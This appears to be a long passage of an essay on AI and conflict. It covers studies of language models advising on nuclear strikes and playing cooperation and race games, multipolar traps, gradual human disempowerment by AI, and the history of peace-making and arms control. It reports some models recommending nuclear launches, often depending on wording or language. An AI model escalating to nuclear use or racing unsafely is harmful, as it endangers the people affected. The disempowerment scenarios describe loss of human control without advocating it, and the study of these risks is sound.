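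Those associations included restraint. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account. They can't tell whether the associations came from the original writing or from later training.

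### Reasoning in Japanese

Models may also draw on different parts of the human record in different languages. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise the only nuclear power in a two-country game on its final move. A nuclear launch would win at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, but it did not mention civilians or ethics.

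In one version, the country was so far ahead that it would win anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of the English runs, but in none of the 30 Japanese runs. When the two countries were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was losing badly, it nearly always launched in both languages.

Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Sonnet was told to reason. In the version where launching was unnecessary, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs with English reasoning and 37 per cent with Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty and millions of deaths. He suggests that Japanese writing reflects the memory of the atomic bombings, and notes that Japanese has a family of words for things the bombs irradiated, including pianos, streetcars and trees.

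The French results make this explanation less convincing. France has nuclear weapons and has never suffered a nuclear attack, yet Sonnet did not launch in French either when its side was comfortably ahead. In the same version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English, but it launched in every French run. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. So the language can greatly affect whether some models launch, but not simply because of what happened to the people who speak it.

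The experiment also shows that a seemingly innocuous instruction can have a large effect. Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs when it had no instruction about which language to reason in, and in 93 per cent when it was told to reason in English, which it presumably would have done anyway.

### Cooperation over repeated games

People have also written a great deal about cooperation, and models can draw on that too. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against each other and against simple programs such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. After each phase, strategies that had scored well made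 up more of the population.

The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Against an opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, always cooperating earns about 29 points on average if the chance of ending is 10 per cent, while always defecting earns 14. At 75 per cent, defecting earns more, 5.3 points compared with 4, because the match will probably end before the opponent can retaliate.

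| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models from 2024 and 2025, behaved very differently in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the training data for both presumably covered the game, which is among the most discussed in social science. Gemini almost stopped cooperating when matches were likely to end soon, and it grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had no players left by the third phase.

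In a final tournament, where each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, the two models played against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, as well as a more sophisticated program and some players that moved at random. All three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini recognised that it was among capable opponents. But any player that tends to return cooperation will cooperate more with cooperative partners, whether or not it recognises them. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

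Payne sees similar personalities in these tournaments and in his later nuclear games, with Google's models ruthless and OpenAI's trusting. Their responses to a short future don't fit this pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini changed completely, while OpenAI's model became no less cooperative. In the nuclear games, GPT-5.2 changed under a deadline, while the average level of Gemini's actions hardly moved. Both the models and the games differed, so the comparison doesn't rule out a lasting company style, but it is weak evidence for one.

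### Models in the AI race game

Pham and colleagues had seven models play a race game that people had played for money. In the game, an unsafe move is faster but puts the winner's earnings at risk. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

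The models were also much less varied than people. A computer analysis sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while about 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. If many companies took advice from the same model, their decisions could therefore be far more alike than those of human executives. This would improve safety if the model were cautious but greatly reduce it otherwise.

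Claude Opus 5 followed the incentives more closely than people did. It almost always chose the Unsafe option when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 per cent, and almost never when the maximum was 90 per cent. On this evidence, it had not inherited the human players' indifference to the size of the risk.

The researchers also ran races among three, four or five copies of the same model. Groups of GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16 to 27 per cent of their moves, and groups of GPT-5.4-nano in 84 to 87 per cent. Two models from the same company can therefore differ widely in how recklessly they race.

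Describing a company's executive as cautious or daring changed the results far more than changing the number of players did. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's taste for risk had been almost unrelated to how they played. A model told that its executive loves risk is following an instruction, so its choices are weak evidence of any preference of its own.

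It's also doubtful whether every model understands the game well enough to have a strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 37 per cent of those that required it to work out the current state of the race and 22 per cent of those about what would happen next. Such a model can make moves that look like a strategy even if it can't work out who is ahead.

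Small changes in presentation also affected Qwen's choices. The researchers told the same race as several stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Some of the stories changed Qwen's choices when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe, although the game was identical. The seven newer models may well track the race better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

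### One model in several settings

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the nuclear studies, which makes it possible to compare its behaviour in different settings:

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 reached or recommended nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne's crises without a deadline | about 17% of its games |
| Payne's crises with a deadline | 100% of its games |
| Touchent's game, where a launch wins at once | 93 to 100% of runs |
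| Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios | under 2% of answers |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many turns in which to escalate in a game but makes only one decision in a multiple-choice scenario, and Payne's figures include threats and accidents. But the differences are too large for this to explain fully. GPT-5.2 seems to have learned many ways of behaving in a conflict, with the rules and wording of each experiment bringing out different ones. A fixed disposition to escalate would have produced more nuclear use in the multiple-choice scenarios, and a firm taboo against nuclear weapons would have prevented most of their use in Touchent's game.

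The multiple-choice results also show that a model's advice can change when only the order of the answers does. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and models gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A government that asked only once would not know that it might have received different advice by asking again.

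Still, different models often respond differently to the same prompt, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Something in their training makes some models more likely to escalate than others. These experiments don't show whether that comes from the human record or from what developers did afterwards, because the companies don't publish enough about either. They also don't show that models are more warlike than people, because Payne's crises and the other two nuclear studies had no human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame about a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it did not include nuclear options.

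The prompt strongly influences a model's behavior, so whoever writes the instructions can make the model more cautious. This is only partly reassuring, because a real crisis would create many of the same pressures as Payne's scenarios, including deadlines, anxious allies and warnings that the enemy is about to strike. An official who pasted the day's intelligence reports into a model might unintentionally create a prompt that encourages escalation.

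Researchers could test how much the human record contributes to escalation by training a model without the literature on nuclear strategy. If the model then escalated less, Panda and Reddie's advice to write more about restraint would look more promising. If it escalated just as much, developers would do better to focus on later training and the instructions models receive.

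## How competition can produce a future nobody chose

A developer that trained its models on books about restraint could still lose customers to one that didn't. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, called this a multipolar trap. Competitors who refuse to sacrifice a shared value fall behind, and once everyone has sacrificed it, nobody is ahead. Alexander names whatever keeps such a system going after the ancient god Moloch, though his point is that nobody is in charge of it.

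### A lake full of fish farms

In one of his examples, a thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake and earn $1,000 a month before pollution. The waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so they all end up with nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution. He earns $999 while the others get $699, so they start to copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, each of them earns $600, less than the $700 it earned when everyone filtered. Yet any owner who switched his filter back on would earn $299 less.

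The trap depends on how widely the harm is spread. If three companies each owned a third of the farms, every filter would save its owner about $333, so self-interest would be enough to keep the lake clean. An owner will pay for a filter only if it bears more than 30 per cent of the harm. Only a few companies lead the field in AI, but most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who own no part of them.

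*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. That would not save this lake, because an owner who cared about the others' earnings a twentieth as much as his own would value a filter at about $51, which is less than it costs. A little public spirit might achieve more if it led some owners to punish polluters.

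Some bad situations are easier to escape. Alexander also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where citizens must kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule, but it lasts because they expect one another to enforce it. If they came to believe that nobody would, they would have no reason to obey. This is like the stag hunt, where trust is enough to reach the better outcome. The fish farmers are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each would still gain by switching off his filter even if they trusted one another completely.

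### What holds these traps back

Alexander gives several reasons why competition has not yet stripped away everything people value. One is that resources are sometimes plentiful. The first rats on an island full of food have time to make art, but once their descendants are numerous enough to eat all the food, only those that give up everything except competing will survive. Physical limits help too, since even a slave owner who cares only about output has to let his slaves eat and sleep. People can also coordinate, for example by fining fish farmers who switch off their filters. Finally, competitors often win by giving people what they want, as companies do with customers and politicians with voters. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts these four restraints in Alexander's essay and thinks there are others.

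Alexander expects technology to weaken all of these limits on competition. A machine worker needs no sleep, and a population that can copy itself in minutes could use up any surplus. The case is least clear for coordination, because technology can also help people reach agreements and check that others are keeping them. Alexander considers whether a strict government could ban harmful competition at home, but thinks it would probably lose to foreign rivals that allowed it. He puts his hope in a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition. Relying on one would require extraordinary trust in whoever built it.

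### How farming spread

Assadi makes a more modest argument, based partly on history. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition produces it and hardly anyone would have chosen it. This excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explained that he means what people would have chosen beforehand. People living in such a future may well approve of it, because competition can also change what people want.

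His main example is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. According to *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers*, farmers also weaned their children earlier and had less time between births.

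A small difference in growth rates would have been enough for farmers to outnumber foragers. Suppose farmers start as 1 per cent of a population and their numbers grow half a percentage point a year faster than the foragers'. After a thousand years, farmers would make up about 60 per cent of the population, even if nobody had fought or changed their way of life.

The move to farming seems to have harmed early farmers' health. Adult height roughly reflects how well people ate and how often they were ill as children. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and more infections in settled communities. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the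 Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth took about 6,000 years to recover.

But in some regions people stayed the same height or grew taller, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes varied changes rather than a uniform decline. We also don't know what foragers thought about farming, as Assadi admits. Many families presumably chose to farm, perhaps sensibly once their neighbours had taken the best hunting grounds, but none of them chose a world of farmers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the decision.

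### Three ways to avoid such a future

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which might let people choose their future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Countries might agree to form one, or a single country might conquer the rest. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1 to 15 per cent with the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests a similar acceleration could take a country that now has about 15 per cent, such as China or the United States, to 95 per cent.

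Another is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate powers make and enforce rules without a government above them. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and moved along one spot each day. Anyone who cheated would be in someone else's spot, so the fishers could police the system themselves.

The last is a strong defensive advantage. If a community is safe from attack, it can live as it likes, however inefficiently. Some foragers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. But safety that comes late protects only the values that have survived competition until then. A community that wanted to preserve other values would have to compete hard until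 it was safe and still care about those values afterwards.

These conditions make choice possible but do not guarantee it. A world government might allow harmful competition, or break up. Assadi points out that even if it lasted a million years, that would be a tiny part of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

### A lower bound

Assadi argues that if none of the three conditions holds, an evolutionary future is hard to avoid. Its probability is then at least the probability that all three are missing. Suppose we think there is a 0.7 probability that no world government will last. If there is none, we put the probability that strong coordination will also be missing at 0.7. If both are missing, we put the probability of no strong defensive advantage at 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is Assadi's:

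0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29

Of 100 possible futures, 70 have no world government. Of those 70, 49 also lack strong coordination, and of those 49, about 29 also lack a defensive advantage.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions failed, because the conditions affect one another. The distrust that keeps countries from forming a world government probably also makes them worse at keeping treaties, so strong coordination should be rarer among the 70 futures than among all 100. A defensive advantage should be more common among the 70, because it makes conquest harder and a world government therefore less likely.

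The result is a lower bound because competition might still determine the future even if one of the conditions held. But it assumes that unrestrained competition always leads to a future almost nobody would have chosen. If that happened only half the time, the bound would fall to about 0.15. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 20 per cent, the bound falls from 0.29 to about 0.24.

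Assadi is right that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one condition will hold, but they need not be very confident in any particular one. If each condition had a 63 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones failed, the bound would be only about 5 per cent.

### Minds that can be copied for work

AI could bring such a future closer by changing who competes. Assadi considers a world where digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Their owners, or the minds themselves, could copy the most productive ones and edit them to work harder. This is again selection on AI systems, but here the systems would make up most of the world's population, so a change in their values would largely be a change in the world's values.

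Suppose one digital worker in a thousand has no interest in music and uses the time saved to make 5 per cent more copies of itself than the others do in each round of copying. After 200 rounds, workers like it would make up about 95 per cent of the population. That would take less than four years at one round a week, while 200 human generations of 25 years each would take 5,000 years. Assadi mentions music only as an illustration, but he also cites Bostrom's darker possibility that digital minds might lose the capacity for conscious experience if it did not help them compete.

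This could happen even if developers learned to make AI do what they intended. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with what he calls "locust-like" ones, which favour growth and power for their own sake. If two groups of digital minds are settling other star systems and one devotes a tenth of its resources to beauty, the other can put more into ships. How much this matters depends on defensive advantage, that is, on whether late arrivals can take territory from those already there.

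### When institutions no longer need people

Competition could also produce a future nobody wanted even if every AI system obeyed its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives those in charge a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

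Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, far less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A company that insisted on human oversight might be too slow to survive. Young people might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would give employers another reason to automate.

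Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes from AI. Such a government could also automate its police and army, so it would no longer need to worry that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Those governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power.

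That is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose influence. Suppose people control 90 of an economy's 100 units of spending, and later control 180 of 3,600. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen to 5 per cent, and the rest of the economy can outbid them for almost anything. If AI companies wanted the land and energy needed to produce food, people might struggle to afford it, which would be absolute disempowerment.

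A government could replace lost wages with payments to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would protect incomes, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. *Position* therefore recommends taxing AI early, while governments still have a reason to look after workers. Norway's experience with oil gives this some support, since the country was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

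The change could begin before any AI works on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could displace people who work alone if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people lose influence and have no realistic way to recover it. They note that judging this involves deciding which kinds of influence matter.

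In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, as though society would slide towards catastrophe without anyone fighting back. The objection is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. They answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, while better surveillance would make protest harder. But that explains failure late in the process better than failure early on, when workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Jedlička doesn't expect opposition to solve everything, either. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the AI arrives.

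### Whether people could still choose

Modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and many people have no children because they don't want any. Assadi accepts that people today have a lot of freedom to ignore competition, but thinks this freedom may not last. People can make such choices because economies have grown faster than populations. If there is a limit to how efficiently anyone can use a fixed amount of resources, economic growth must eventually slow, and population could then catch up. He is unsure whether human populations would, and notes that earlier predictions of imminent overpopulation were badly wrong. The argument is stronger for digital minds, which could multiply as fast as someone could supply computers to run them.

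Rapid technological change also protects us. A practice that wins under one technology may be useless under the next, so selection has too little time to spread the best competitors everywhere. Assadi expects this protection to disappear if technology stops advancing. Digital minds might remove it sooner, since they could go through hundreds of rounds of copying between major inventions.

On the other hand, AI might help people keep the values they choose. An AI system need not age or die, it can store exact copies of its goals, and its owners could reset it if those goals drifted. Assadi thinks a civilisation that relied on such systems to make decisions and enforce laws might keep its values indefinitely. But a system with fixed values can still lose to one with more competitive values, so this works only if something also keeps rivals in check. It would also matter a great deal who chose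 the values. Assadi would count the future as chosen even if only a small group chose it.

An unchosen future might also turn out well. Competition between farming societies eventually led to a world in which most people live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors did. In a 2026 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers whether human values might survive among many competing AIs. One commenter took the talk to suggest that competition might favour friendship, play and even democracy. The commenter disagreed, partly because an AI that acquired more chips could run more copies of itself. People cooperate partly because they can't copy themselves. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He argues only that what spreads and what is good are different things, so it would be surprising if they always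 coincided.

That uncertainty makes it harder to know how much we should give up to prevent such a future. A world government could stop the competition, but it could also become a tyranny, with no rivals to overthrow it and no other societies where its subjects could see people living differently. Assadi therefore thinks promoting coordination between separate powers may be more promising.

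## How people have ended wars and restrained competition before

Groups without a common government have often made peace with one another, but that peace is hard to keep. Glowacki (2024) explains why in *The evolution of peace*. In small societies without strong leaders, a few young men can organise a raid without asking anyone. Such raids are fairly safe for the raiders and can win them captives and prestige, but they harm the rest of their group. The victims' relatives seldom know who the raiders were, so they may take revenge on any member of the group. Trade suffers, and people abandon good land near the border because of the danger.

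Peace depends on every potential raider holding back. Suppose a group has 150 young men, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting a raid in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the 150th power, or about 22 per cent. If the group cut each man's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of a year without raids would rise to 86 per cent.

In August 2011 the Daasanach and the Hamar, two herding peoples in southern Ethiopia, held peace meetings where they buried weapons and their elders promised to punish offenders. On 17 September a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man dead at a watering hole the two groups shared. A week later five young Hamar killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge.

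### What helps groups keep the peace

Glowacki argues that groups can change what a raider stands to gain or lose. Trade discourages raids because a raid can cut off something that everyone wants. Some Enga people in Papua New Guinea said they stopped fighting so that Australian officials would keep supplying salt and steel axes. Groups can also punish their own members. When about 150 young Daasanach planned an attack, the older men beat them with sticks until they gave it up.

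After a killing, the attackers' group has to convince the victims' group that it doesn't intend more killings. It may pay compensation or even execute the killer, as the Curripaco of South America have done. Mediators can help the two sides agree on a payment. Colonial governments often reduced raiding by punishing raiders and opening other routes to wealth and status, though they also inflicted a great deal of violence themselves.

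These institutions can also be used to wage war. A group that can discipline its young men can conscript them, and a leader who can negotiate for everyone can lead everyone into battle. Glowacki concludes that people became better at waging war as they became better at making peace.

In a commentary published with the article, the philosopher Michael Antony objects that this doesn't follow from the logic of peace. Glowacki has shown that some abilities people use to make peace can also serve war, which is true of most useful abilities. Other ways of making peace might make war less likely without making it deadlier. Antony seems right, because an army has much more use for a chain of command than for a mediator or an agreed scale of compensation. People who want peace therefore have some choice about which institutions to strengthen.

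Agustín Fuentes, Nam Kim and Marc Kissel argue in their commentary that people also fight because they believe their community needs them to, a motive that an account based on private gains and losses can miss. Denying a raider loot and prestige may not stop him if he thinks he is saving his people.

### Competition inside bodies and hives

Unlike human raiders, workers in many ant species can't gain from a war that harms their colony, as Glowacki points out. They can't reproduce, so they pass on their genes only through their queen. In several species, separate nests peacefully exchange food and workers.

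John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of such changes in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In each transition, things that used to reproduce separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies. A transition can last only if something stops the parts from competing in ways that destroy the whole.

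The parts of an organism often have no way to gain at each other's expense. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, each of its two copies of a gene usually has an even chance of getting into any one of them, so neither gains by harming the other. But some genes get into more than their share. Male mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype can pass it to more than 90 per cent of their young, although two copies often kill a mouse or leave it sterile. In cancer, similarly, cells multiply at the expense of the body.

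Honeybee workers police one another by eating one another's eggs. A worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. She has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, the worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is only 0.15. She would therefore gain most by raising her own sons, but she also gains by stopping other workers from raising theirs. Nearly all the males in a hive are the queen's sons.

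None of this ends competition between the larger groups. Many ant colonies fight wars that are often more severe than human ones. The comparison with people is also limited, because human groups can't make their members give up separate interests as completely as worker ants do. Policing is easier for people to copy, because it works even when everyone would like to cheat.

### Sharing a resource without a ruler

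The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had managed to share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, sometimes for centuries. Many economists had assumed that such people would ruin the resource unless a government took control of it or divided it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet:

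- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and users' duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most users can help change the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
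- Large systems consist of smaller groups that manage local matters.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, one of Elinor Ostrom's cases, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to check. Ostrom also described Turkish fishers who rotated between fishing spots.

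Monitoring and punishment support each other. Most people will follow a rule if they think others do, but nobody wants to be the only one. Small penalties work because they remind occasional offenders that others are watching, without driving them out of the arrangement. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found that the evidence mostly supported Ostrom's conditions.

But the groups she based her theory on had at most about 15,000 members, who expected to keep living near one another. Most groups could also turn to a court or a government if their own arrangements failed. States have no such authority above them, and a state that breaks an arms treaty may gain so much that small penalties would not deter it.

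### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run. He cited high rates of violent death in many societies without states, the absence of war between great powers since the Korean War, and the low rate of battle deaths in the early 2000s. He credited stronger governments, trade and wider sympathy for strangers, among other causes.

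How wars compare depends partly on whether we count deaths or the share of people killed. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives middle estimates of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China and 73 million for the Second World War. Scaled to the world's population in 2015, these become about 390 million and 230 million, so the rebellion looks worse. But its death toll is very uncertain and could be a tenth of the estimate. Historians long relied on a drop in the tax census count, which may have happened partly because there were fewer officials to count people.

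Cirillo and Taleb's main objection applies to either measure. They analysed 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The largest wars account for so many of the deaths that the past average is misleading, because it leaves out rare wars larger than any so far. They estimate that the true average is at least one and a half times the recorded one. Over the past 500 years, large wars seem to have occurred at random, at a steady average rate.

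Long gaps are common when wars start at random and at a constant average rate. If wars that kill at least 10 million people happen once a century on average, the chance of none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is e^(−0.81), or about 44 per cent. In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo writes that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically".

That claim is too strong if it means nothing has changed. If the rate of these wars had halved in 1945, the chance of an 81-year gap would be 67 per cent. The gap is fairly likely whether or not the rate fell, so it is weak evidence either way. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could statistically distinguish it from luck.

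In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared how often countries used force with how often they had the opportunity to use it. Apart from a drop after the Cold War, he found no lasting decline in this rate over two centuries, and no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large. He thought that international orders, such as the Western alliance after 1945, could reduce war among their members but might also create conflict with rival orders. Similarly, peace inside an ant colony doesn't prevent war between colonies.

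Recent figures are worse than those Pinker had when he wrote his book. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, eight of them between states. Both figures are the highest since its records began in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses data from the same programme but puts the total at more than 255,000.

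On the lower figure, organised violence killed about 3 in every 100,000 people in 2025. The median among hunter-gatherers in the surveys described earlier was about 165, so Pinker's long-run comparison might still hold. However, those surveys are disputed, and small societies are hard to compare with the whole world. A single war that killed 100 million people would also cause as many deaths as about 400 years of organised violence at the 2025 rate. Death rates in ordinary years are therefore a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophic war, and a few bad years don't prove that the risk has risen.

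### Three attempts at restraint

Specific agreements are easier to judge than the whole history of war, because we can see what each one limited and whether the parties kept to it.

| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Biological weapons | US and Soviet nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments limited | Production and consumption | Development, production and stockpiling | Missiles and bombers, later also warheads |
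| How others could detect cheating | National reports and air measurements | Spies and defectors, with no routine inspections | Satellites, later also inspections |
| What happened | Nearly complete phase-out | A huge secret Soviet programme | Deep cuts, but no binding limits since February 2026 |

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later to stop using them almost entirely. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got extra time and money to switch.

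The incentives were unusually favourable. An American government analysis from the time estimated that the cost to the United States would be about $21 billion and the benefit about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States therefore had reason to act whatever other countries did. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, so they had less reason to resist.

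Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen since 2012. The gas had drifted across borders, so others could use measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China without needing permission to enter a factory. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that the protocol originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in about 2066.

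The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further on paper by banning a whole class of weapons, which the United States had already decided to give up. But the convention doesn't provide for routine inspections. A country that suspects another of violating it can only consult that country or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected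 to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The lack of inspections doesn't fully explain this failure, since most members of the convention seem to have obeyed it. Many of them had no interest in biological weapons. The Soviet leaders did, and some of them believed that the Americans were cheating too. A ban without inspections can work among the countries that least need one because they don't want the weapon.

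In the 1972 agreements known as SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. Later treaties required cuts and allowed inspections. The last of them, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the two countries could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year and exchanged data twice a year.

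The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. The United States and Russia, which hold nearly 90 per cent of today's warheads, have just over 10,500 between them, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*. The number fell partly because of treaties, but also because the Cold War ended and both countries had far more warheads than they needed.

Verification under the New START treaty broke down before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its part in verification. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not responded when the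 treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister then said his country would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

### When inspections are dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse to let inspectors check for secret cheating because the inspectors may learn too much. A visit to check that a base contains no banned missiles may also show a rival how to attack it. An agreement has to make cheating visible enough to reassure one side without making the other too vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

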